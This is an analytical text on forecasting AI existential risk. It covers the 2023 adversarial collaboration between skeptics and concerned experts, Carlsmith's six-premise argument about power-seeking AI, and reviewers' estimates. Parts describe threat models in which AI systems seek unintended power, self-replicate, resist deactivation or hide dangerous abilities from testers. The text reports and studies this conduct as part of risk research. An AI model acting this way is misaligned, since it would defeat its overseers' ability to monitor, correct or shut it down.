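Karger also thought the error had little effect on LEAP's overall results, because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. This is fair, and titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands. But the 23% was the survey's closest thing to an answer on whether AI would transform the world by 2030, and the institute had quoted it twice when introducing the results.

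### The limits of a score

The forecaster whose dread raised her credence in extinction from 5% to 8% might still forecast test scores and company revenues well, and her results on those questions would be the same without the dread. A good score would show that she follows AI closely, and a bad one might lead her to change how she thinks about the next few years, but neither would measure the 3 percentage points that dread added.

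The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and may do more to separate the two groups. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Hadshar reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 9% for AI experts, although only five AI experts answered. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't. The question is about what AI can do, not how much harm it will cause.

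Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 will also resolve, but they will hardly affect anyone's score. If none happens, an expert who said 0.35% would lose about a tenth of a cent under the quadratic rule with a top reward of $100. Even the forecasts for 2100 would receive similar scores. If humanity survives the century, someone who gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction would earn only 9 cents less than someone who gave it a 0.38% chance.

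## Adversarial collaboration between AI skeptics and concerned experts

Scores on near-term questions won't settle the dispute about AI risk by 2100, so some researchers have asked the two sides to investigate it together. Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after four months of debate in the XPT. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to find out why.

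### Rules for working with an opponent

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" for joint work by people who disagree. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists designing decisive tests together. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the 2023 study, give two main rules, which a neutral umpire often enforces. Each side must first show that it can describe the other's view fairly. Both sides must then agree in advance on what evidence would move each of them towards the other's position. The second rule guards against motivated reasoning, because people who have already named the evidence that would change their minds can't easily dismiss it later.

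In many fields, the opponents can then collect new data. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 participants in the United States that tested rival hypotheses about how political ideology relates to the way people update their beliefs on evidence. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so the participants in the 2023 collaboration had to look for events that would happen before then and forecast how those events would change their minds.

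Opponents don't always change their minds, even when they have data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that each theory had evolved a little.

Searching for a test that everyone accepts can also lead away from the main dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that such tests may concern only a peripheral prediction of each theory. Similarly, both camps can forecast questions about AI in 2030, but those questions may have little to do with why the camps disagree about 2100.

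### How the 2023 study worked

The skeptics came from the XPT. They had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their careful explanations and cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers found them by starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and then searching more widely.

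Before the project, the organisers asked the skeptics to read essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on the danger from AI. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from organisations including Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other camp. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's credence on the larger question. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative.

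The published report gives every participant an alias, with names from A to K for skeptics and P to Z for concerned participants. The aliases kept readers from learning who had said what, but they didn't hide from participants which camp their opponents were in.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The organisers used those answers and each person's overall forecast to calculate the chance of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

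### Little movement in eight weeks

The two camps barely converged on the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Almost all of the change came from the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study began, and regulators were starting to react.

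Another concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans don't soon go extinct. Someone who makes that change may be as worried as before, because they have moved probability to an outcome the definition leaves out. A fifth participant found the record of early humans driving related species to extinction less bleak than expected, and the sixth gave no reason.

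Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One of the five who raised their forecasts had noticed an inconsistency. This skeptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied it by ten, to 0.00001%.

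The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news but didn't join the discussions, so it can't show how much the collaboration itself changed anyone's forecast. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, presented the project as an exploration of the method's limits.

### Two ways to multiply the same steps

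Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the camps stayed so far apart. In a survey after the project, members of each camp listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the other camp's arguments mostly matched what that camp had written. Both camps knew, for instance, that skeptics considered it very hard to kill every human and that concerned participants considered alignment an unsolved technical problem.

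A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list of arguments left out the first one, which was that human survival requires many things to go right.

The disagreement about what happens by default may matter more than any other. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained that skeptics tend to list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants list the steps that lead to survival and multiply those. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 50% chance. If humanity goes extinct only when all four go wrong, the chance of extinction is about 6%. If humanity survives only when all four go right, the chance of extinction is about 94%. Two people could agree on the 50% chance for each step and still differ by about 88 percentage points because they assume different defaults.

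Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Skeptics thought such an AI might still lack robots, leave some important tasks to people, or never be widely used. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

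### What would change each camp's mind

The table gives median answers for some of the candidate cruxes. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The unconditional medians were about 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned experts.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
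|---|---|---|---|---|
| The XPT's superforecasters raise their median for AI extinction to at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
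| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The first two rows show the questions with the highest VOI for the skeptics and the concerned participants respectively, among those due by 2030. Each group would learn most from finding out that like-minded people had changed their minds. The alignment researchers' views would make no difference to the median skeptic. One skeptic, Gus, reasoned that these researchers thought very differently from him, so if they hadn't already convinced him, their changing their minds shouldn't either.

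Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in people's judgment than loyalty to a group. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too, but you can't infer the same from people whose reasoning you consider faulty.

The feat in the last row is impressive, but by the participants' own forecasts it should hardly affect the dispute. Both groups thought it unlikely by 2030, and the concerned group gave it a lower probability than the skeptics did. The median skeptic's risk estimate would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant's would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't.

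Participants disagreed about what even a dramatic change in the economy would mean. The organisers asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said the risk would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. One concerned participant, Vincent, would raise their forecast to 60%, because such growth would require very powerful AI. Another, Stella, would lower theirs to 1%. The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so Stella thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful systems.

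### The value of discrimination

VOI measures how much one person expects to learn from an answer. The organisers used the value of discrimination (VOD) to find questions that would bring two people's credences closer together. VOD measures how much an answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between those credences.

They measured the gap on a logarithmic scale. Suppose two people hold credences a and b. The first would gain something, on a logarithmic scoring rule, by switching to the second's view if the second were right, and the second would gain something by the opposite switch. The two expected gains add up to

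D = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

If q is the chance that the answer is yes, then

VOD = D now − [q × D if yes + (1 − q) × D if no]

A positive VOD means the two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more. Since they may assign different probabilities to a yes answer, the organisers combine the two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

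The question with the highest median VOD was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The organisers calculated this question's VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median pair, ranked by the share of their disagreement that the answer was expected to remove, was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. The values of D below are calculated from their forecasts using base-10 logarithms.

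| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% (odds of 0.176), and Yael put it at 31.5% (odds of 0.460). The geometric mean of the odds is 0.285, so their combined probability of a yes, q, is 22.2%. The expected disagreement, D, after the answer is 22.2% × 0.696 + 77.8% × 0.401 = 0.466. The VOD is therefore about 0.026, or 5.3% of the pair's present disagreement.

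Rosenberg and colleagues also express this result in percentage points, saying that the gap should shrink from 22.7 to 21.48. The rounded forecasts instead give an expected gap of 22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is a reduction of about 1.0 point rather than 1.2. The published figure comes from taking 5.35% off 22.7, but the 5.35% is a reduction in D, not in the percentage-point gap. The error is small, and either way the best question the study found would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

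Yael and Blake should expect different amounts of convergence. Using Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own credence to move in either direction on average and Blake's hardly moves at all. Using Blake's 15%, the average gap is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks the answer will probably be no and that Yael will then become less worried. The expected convergence therefore comes from their disagreement about what METR will find.

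If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael will be further apart than before, which was the general pattern. The question narrows the gap mainly because the concerned participants would become less worried if the dangerous abilities failed to appear, not because the two camps would move toward each other's views.

Other questions would widen the disagreement between the camps. Riley, who was concerned, put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, put it at one in a billion. Riley would lower the estimate to 15% if the alignment researchers halved theirs, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire's estimate wouldn't change in either case. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the gap between Riley and Claire should grow by about three percentage points.

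### Where the METR question stands

The answer can't be no before the deadline of 31 December 2030, but it becomes yes as soon as there is credible evidence that METR or a similar project has found all three abilities in leading models, in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. A model that could copy itself but couldn't resist a shutdown wouldn't count. If several projects disagree, a panel will try to determine the majority view among them.

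A yes answer might not settle much, because forecasters could accept it and still dispute what it meant. One skeptic, James, pointed out that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form. Blake would have given a far lower probability to a model doing these things in the real world without prompting. Eve, another skeptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically met the test.

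A yes would even reassure some concerned participants. One, called Ume, would lower their forecast from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a dangerous model clever enough to pass would probably be clever enough to hide its abilities, so a model that displayed them openly would probably share its developers' aims.

### Wider outcomes and longer periods

If the camps had disagreed mainly about whether AI could kill the last survivors in remote places, they should have agreed more about a disaster that left many people alive. The organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and about a set of six outcomes: three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and two kinds of collapse in well-being. A collapse in well-being meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

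| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, end of study | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

Up to 2100, a wider definition greatly reduces the ratio between the concerned experts' and skeptics' forecasts but increases the difference in percentage points. Only the longer period reduces both.

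The camps also spread the risk very differently over time. The median skeptic gave one of the six outcomes a 12% chance between 2100 and 2200 and a 20% chance between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group's medians for those periods were 3% and 1%. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% instead of 30%, because the medians of separate questions need not add up.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the 1,000-year result as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is a fair reading, but the skeptics' 30% covers more than takeover or extinction by AI, including a government using AI to build a surveillance state in which people are miserable. The skeptics' median probability of a collapse in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI was 4%, compared with 2% for the concerned group.

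The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450, while three skeptics said never. Some participants didn't consider displacement a bad outcome, so these dates are not necessarily forecasts of disaster.

### Facts, standards of evidence or motives

Some of the disagreement is clearly about facts. In the survey of long-run outcomes, the two groups differed most on whether powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median probability was 12%, and the skeptics' was about 0.02%. Concerned participants thought that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to take resources from humans. Skeptics replied that most possible goals don't require killing anyone, that violence has serious downsides, and that an AI trained on human data would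 probably absorb human values. These are claims about how AI systems will behave, and evidence could in principle support either side.

The camps also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a lifetime, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves. Blake compared the warnings about AI to earlier fears of overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought such comparisons work less well for AI than for most subjects.

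Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about what explains this difference. One asked whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI, which might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. Skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument with several steps to explain why it will occur. A third agreed but thought this was no excuse, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

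A good test of motivated belief, based on the first commenter's question, would be to give both camps multi-step arguments on unrelated subjects, some with welcome conclusions and some with unwelcome ones, and see whether each camp applies the same standard to all of them. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to study whether the difference persists in other debates, but have not yet done so.

The concerned participants' forecast for the best outcome in the survey suggests that they were not simply gloomy. They gave a median chance of 38% to a future in which powerful AI is in wide use by 2100 and people in the median country rate their lives above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave it 13.5%. General pessimism should have lowered the concerned group's forecast for this outcome, but they thought both extremes were more likely than the skeptics did. A wish to believe that AI is the most important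 subject in the world could still explain this pattern, as could a sincere belief that AI will be extremely powerful, since either would raise both forecasts.

Motives could also have affected the skeptics' forecasts. Someone who doesn't want to think about a disaster in their children's lifetime could forecast it for the 23rd century instead, and the skeptics did expect most of the danger after 2100. But they gave reasons for the delay, such as the time needed to build robots and get businesses to adopt new technology, and people without such a motive could find those reasons convincing.

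The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it collected probabilities for many outcomes but didn't measure moral values, such as how bad each participant considered extinction or displacement, or how much they cared about future generations. Blake, who said that a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death call for the same policy, put the chance at 1.5%. The remark suggests that at least one skeptic didn't need a low probability to justify doing little. With 11 people in each camp, a questionnaire about values would probably have detected only a very strong link between values and forecasts, but it could still have shown whether the camps differed in their values at all.

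### Problems with the sample and the questions

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly. The gap between 0.12% and 20% is therefore a result of recruitment, and is weak evidence of how far apart AI researchers or forecasters in general are. The organisers also wanted people who would cooperate, so the study may have left out those with the most to lose by changing their minds.

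Open Philanthropy, the funder, had an unusually large part in the design. Its staff recommended some of the concerned participants, and its researchers would judge some of the outcomes. AI counts as the cause of an existential catastrophe only if more than 80% of a panel of these researchers believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. Half of the panel works on global health and half on long-run risks, which may balance its outlook, but a skeptic could reasonably ask for judges from outside the organisation.

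Several of the crux questions depended on people whom only one side trusted. The clearest case is the question about a theoretical solution to alignment. The concerned camp would choose the judges, so it isn't surprising that a favourable verdict would not change the median skeptic's forecast. An event that both sides could observe would have been a fairer test.

The conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. The organisers asked twice about the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred within three years, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants gave a median of 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The 17% was below their forecast without any disasters, but individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

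Participants may not be good at predicting their own reactions either. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their estimates because of governments' attention to AI that spring. An agreement about what would change someone's mind is useful only if that person can predict it, so poor self-prediction would affect the whole method.

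Chance also affected the ranking of the questions. When the organisers drew new random samples from their 22 participants, only a few questions kept their places, and most of the skeptics' ranking was noise. A larger study might find better cruxes, but there is a limit to how much of the disagreement any single question can resolve, because two people who knew of a question that would settle most of their dispute, and agreed about its likely answer, would already disagree less.

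### A joint statement by two other camps

Opponents can also collaborate by writing down what they agree on. *AI 2027* presents a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, while the essay "AI as Normal Technology" expects AI to change society gradually. In 2025, people who had worked on each published a joint statement. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of general intelligence, that such intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that alignment was still an unsolved problem.

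These two camps seem to disagree mostly about when very capable AI will arrive. In the 2023 study, both camps expected it by 2100 but disagreed about what it would do. The joint statement is easier to read than a table of conditional forecasts, but it is a weaker test of agreement, because someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and someone who gives it 50% can both sign a statement that alignment is unsolved.

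## Risk models that list probability and value separately

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow points, which flatten on impact. They argued that the old bullets too often failed to stop an armed attacker. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said hollow points caused far worse wounds. A proposed law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

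The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in the journal *Science* in 1976, thought the trouble came from asking which bullet was best. To answer that, a ballistics expert has to decide how much a suspect's wounds matter compared with an officer's safety, and nobody had elected the experts to decide it. Meanwhile, council members were arguing about ballistics, which they had no training in. Hammond and Adelman gave each group only the questions it was qualified to answer:

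1. They identified three effects that mattered to the public: how well a bullet stops an attacker, how badly it injures the person shot, and how much it endangers bystanders.
2. Officials and representatives of the public rated imaginary bullets that differed only in those three effects. A statistical analysis of the ratings gave the weight each person put on each effect.
3. Ballistics and medical experts rated real bullets on the same three effects, without saying which one the police should use.
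4. Hammond and Adelman multiplied the experts' ratings by the weights and added up the results for each bullet.

The second step infers values from judgments, a technique Hammond had first used on clinicians. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how he analysed clinicians' estimates of 39 patients' intelligence from inkblot tests. The resulting formulas predicted the same clinicians' estimates for another 39 patients, with a median correlation of 0.85. Unlike a clinician's estimate of intelligence, the weight an official puts on injury cannot be checked against a test to see whether it is right.

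The following made-up ratings, on which a higher number is always better, show how the method works.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Mildness of injury | Safety of bystanders | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on stopping power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Police's choice | 90 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 72 |
| Third option | 65 | 60 | 65 | 63 | 64 |

An official who weights the three effects equally prefers the third option, while one who cares mainly about stopping power prefers the police's choice. They can disagree about the best option even if they accept all the same ratings. The third option rates better than the old bullet on every effect, so it would score higher whatever the weights.

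People in Denver weighted the three effects differently, and the final calculation weighted them equally. The highest-scoring bullet was a hollow point, but not the one the police had recommended. The experts rated it better than the old bullet at stopping attackers, with less injury and less danger to bystanders. The council accepted it, and the police adopted it.

Expert ratings alone would not have settled the matter. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal project from the same period, compared factory-loaded cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people. A city could use that comparison to fill in the first column of the table, but it would still have to decide how much value to place on incapacitation.

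The Denver case was also easy because one bullet was better than the old one in every respect and experts could test bullets in a laboratory. Experts on AI risk have to forecast events that have never happened, and their forecasts differ far more than ballistics ratings do.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to break AI risk into steps is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimates the probability of one route to disaster by 2070, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have. He divides this route into premises and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

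| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
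| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit the premises. He warns readers not to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

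In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which estimates he changed. The last premise can't account for most of the increase, because raising it from 95% to 100% would bring the total to only 5.4%.

### A value judgment at the end of the chain

The first five premises are about what will happen, so two people who disagree about them expect different events. Some of their terms are vague, though, and Carlsmith says the premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market. The sixth premise is mostly about how good or bad a future without human control would be. In a later post, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith calls it "substantially a matter of philosophy/ethics rather than empirical forecasting".

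The premise also contains some questions of fact. A person might be hopeful about a world run by AI because they expect the systems to be conscious and happy, or to share some human aims. Someone else might expect all very intelligent minds to arrive at the same goals. Carlsmith doubts that they would adopt those goals just because the goals are right, since a program designed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He leaves open whether people should one day choose to share power with AI, but worries that they might lose it without choosing to.

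Removing the sixth premise leaves a 5.4% probability that humanity permanently loses power. Including the premise at 50% gives a total of 2.7%. A reader who saw only the totals might think that the person who said 2.7% considered AI takeover about half as likely as Carlsmith does, even though both give it the same probability.

Setting the premise at 50% doesn't make the model neutral either, because 50% is also a judgment about value. It is better to stop at 5.4% and let readers enter their own value for the loss. Ruth, who put the loss from displacement at 50 on a scale where extinction is 100, would calculate an expected loss of 5.4% × 50 = 2.7 if everyone survived. Omar, who put it at 0, would get 0. A yes-or-no premise about catastrophe can't express Ruth's view that losing power would be half as bad as extinction.

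### Where the reviewers disagreed

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report, with funding from his employer, Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters made forecasts alone, discussed them on a shared platform, and made final revisions in May 2023. Twelve other reviewers answered a similar survey. The table leaves out answers that combined several premises, and one answer to the last premise, which the reviewer may have misread.

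| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Range among other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is feasible | 65% | 80% | 10% to over 99% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | under 1% to 95% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% |
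| Overall | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% to over 77% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the rest. The largest difference was on the fifth, where his probability was eight times theirs. They thought AI systems might well cause enormous damage but that people would almost certainly regain control.

The value premise made the disagreement about what will happen look larger than it was. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.21%, about a 25th of Carlsmith's 5.1%. Without the value premise, which comes last, their product is 0.52% and his is 5.4%, so the two forecasts of what will happen differ by a factor of about 10.

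Among the other reviewers, the largest disagreement had very little to do with values. The philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo both gave the last premise 98%, but Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002% and Kokotajlo put it at 65%, more than three million times higher. Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive, while Kokotajlo gave it 75%.

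The last premise mattered more for Leopold Aschenbrenner. He gave it 50% because he thought systems that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and that those values might even be better. His probabilities for the first five premises imply a 1% chance that humanity loses power, so his overall figure was 0.5%.

Carlsmith changed his estimates only a little in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments didn't persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-run questions. He saw even less reason to defer to them on the last premise, because it is largely philosophical. A good record of predicting elections is some evidence of skill at predicting other events, but little evidence of good judgment about whether a world run by machines would be a tragedy.

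### Long chains and the choice of steps

Critics of this method say that long chains of premises produce a final probability that is too low, a problem they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Many people are reluctant to give any premise more than 90%. Six premises at 90% multiply to 53%, and twelve to 28%, so a writer can lower the final probability just by dividing the argument into more steps.

When people estimate a later premise, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. By the fifth premise, the world has already suffered a trillion dollars in damage and failed to act on earlier warnings. A reviewer who pictures today's governments responding to today's AI may give that premise 40% when the right figure is 70%. Correcting this one premise would raise Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5.1% to 9.0%.

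Another, simpler problem is that the conclusion can be true even if some premises are false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his total as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophes of this kind.

In reply to the other criticisms, Carlsmith says that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events really do depend on many conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

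The reviews provide some evidence on whether long chains of premises push totals down. The superforecasters' median for the overall risk was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the premises, as one would expect if long chains have this effect. But a group's median total can differ from the product of its medians even when every member is consistent, so the individual reviewers should be a better test. Nine of them gave usable answers to every question, and eight of those nine stated a total that matches the product of their premise probabilities, which suggests that they simply multiplied. The exception was Kokotajlo, whose premise probabilities multiply to 44% but who put the overall risk at 65%.

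Estimating the whole risk directly isn't necessarily more accurate. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviews experiments in which people misjudged the probability that several things would all happen, tending to start from an obvious number and adjust it too little. Someone who starts from the 65% for the first premise might therefore overestimate the total risk. The review also found that people became too confident when one uncertain conclusion depended on another, because they treated their best guess at each stage as certain. A forecaster who thinks developers will probably solve alignment, and then reasons as if they had, would underestimate the total risk.

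The choice of steps can also affect the result. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument with different claims, including a separate one that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A reader who multiplied the probabilities of these claims could get a different overall probability from the same beliefs.

The direction of the argument may matter even more. Nate Soares, another reviewer, would instead multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, as concerned participants did in the 2023 collaboration. Carlsmith wrote a "positive" version, but it only reverses each premise, so humanity is still safe if any one of the six original premises is false. This version tests whether positive wording changes the estimates, but it doesn't address Soares's doubt that a single piece of good luck would be enough.

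Splitting a risk into steps doesn't remove hope or fear from the estimate for each step either. If fear raised each of the first five probabilities by a tenth, so that 40% became 44%, their product would rise by 61%, from 5.4% to 8.7%. Carlsmith notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about AI, and he expects this to affect his thinking in ways he can't fully correct.

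### Sorting arguments into facts and values

Another approach is to sort the premises of arguments that people have already made. The first version of the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues classified premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. It found no significant disagreement about moral values in the debates on existential risk and jobs. The September 2026 revision also separates forecasts from claims about the present, and covers 1,943 conclusions from interviews released between 2018 and 2026.

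Koçak and colleagues had two language models separately analyse each text and a third combine their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

A low count of moral disagreements might only mean that the speakers rarely mentioned values, so Koçak and colleagues compared what the speakers disagreed about with what they talked about. On existential risk, value judgments made up 16.6% of the premises but only 11.1% of the root disagreements, which are those that didn't depend on another disagreement. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root disagreements. The speakers therefore disagreed about values less often than one would expect from how often they raised them.

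The analysis also shows that a single dispute can involve both facts and values. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They differed on two causal questions, including whether the gains would be widely shared, and on two questions of value, including whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent action for those it harms. In the debate on AI companionship, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether comfort from a machine was the kind of good that mattered, without disputing that chatbots had reduced people's loneliness.

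This design can find where stated arguments conflict, but it counts disagreements without measuring their size. A conflict over whether extinction matters more than poverty counts the same as one over the reliability of a safety test. Koçak and colleagues also cite the 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts as independent support for their view that the dispute isn't mainly moral. This support is limited because the collaboration didn't measure its participants' moral values.

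### Asking about probability and priority separately

A survey can ask each person for a probability and a policy judgment. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares did this at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

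| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the probability at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

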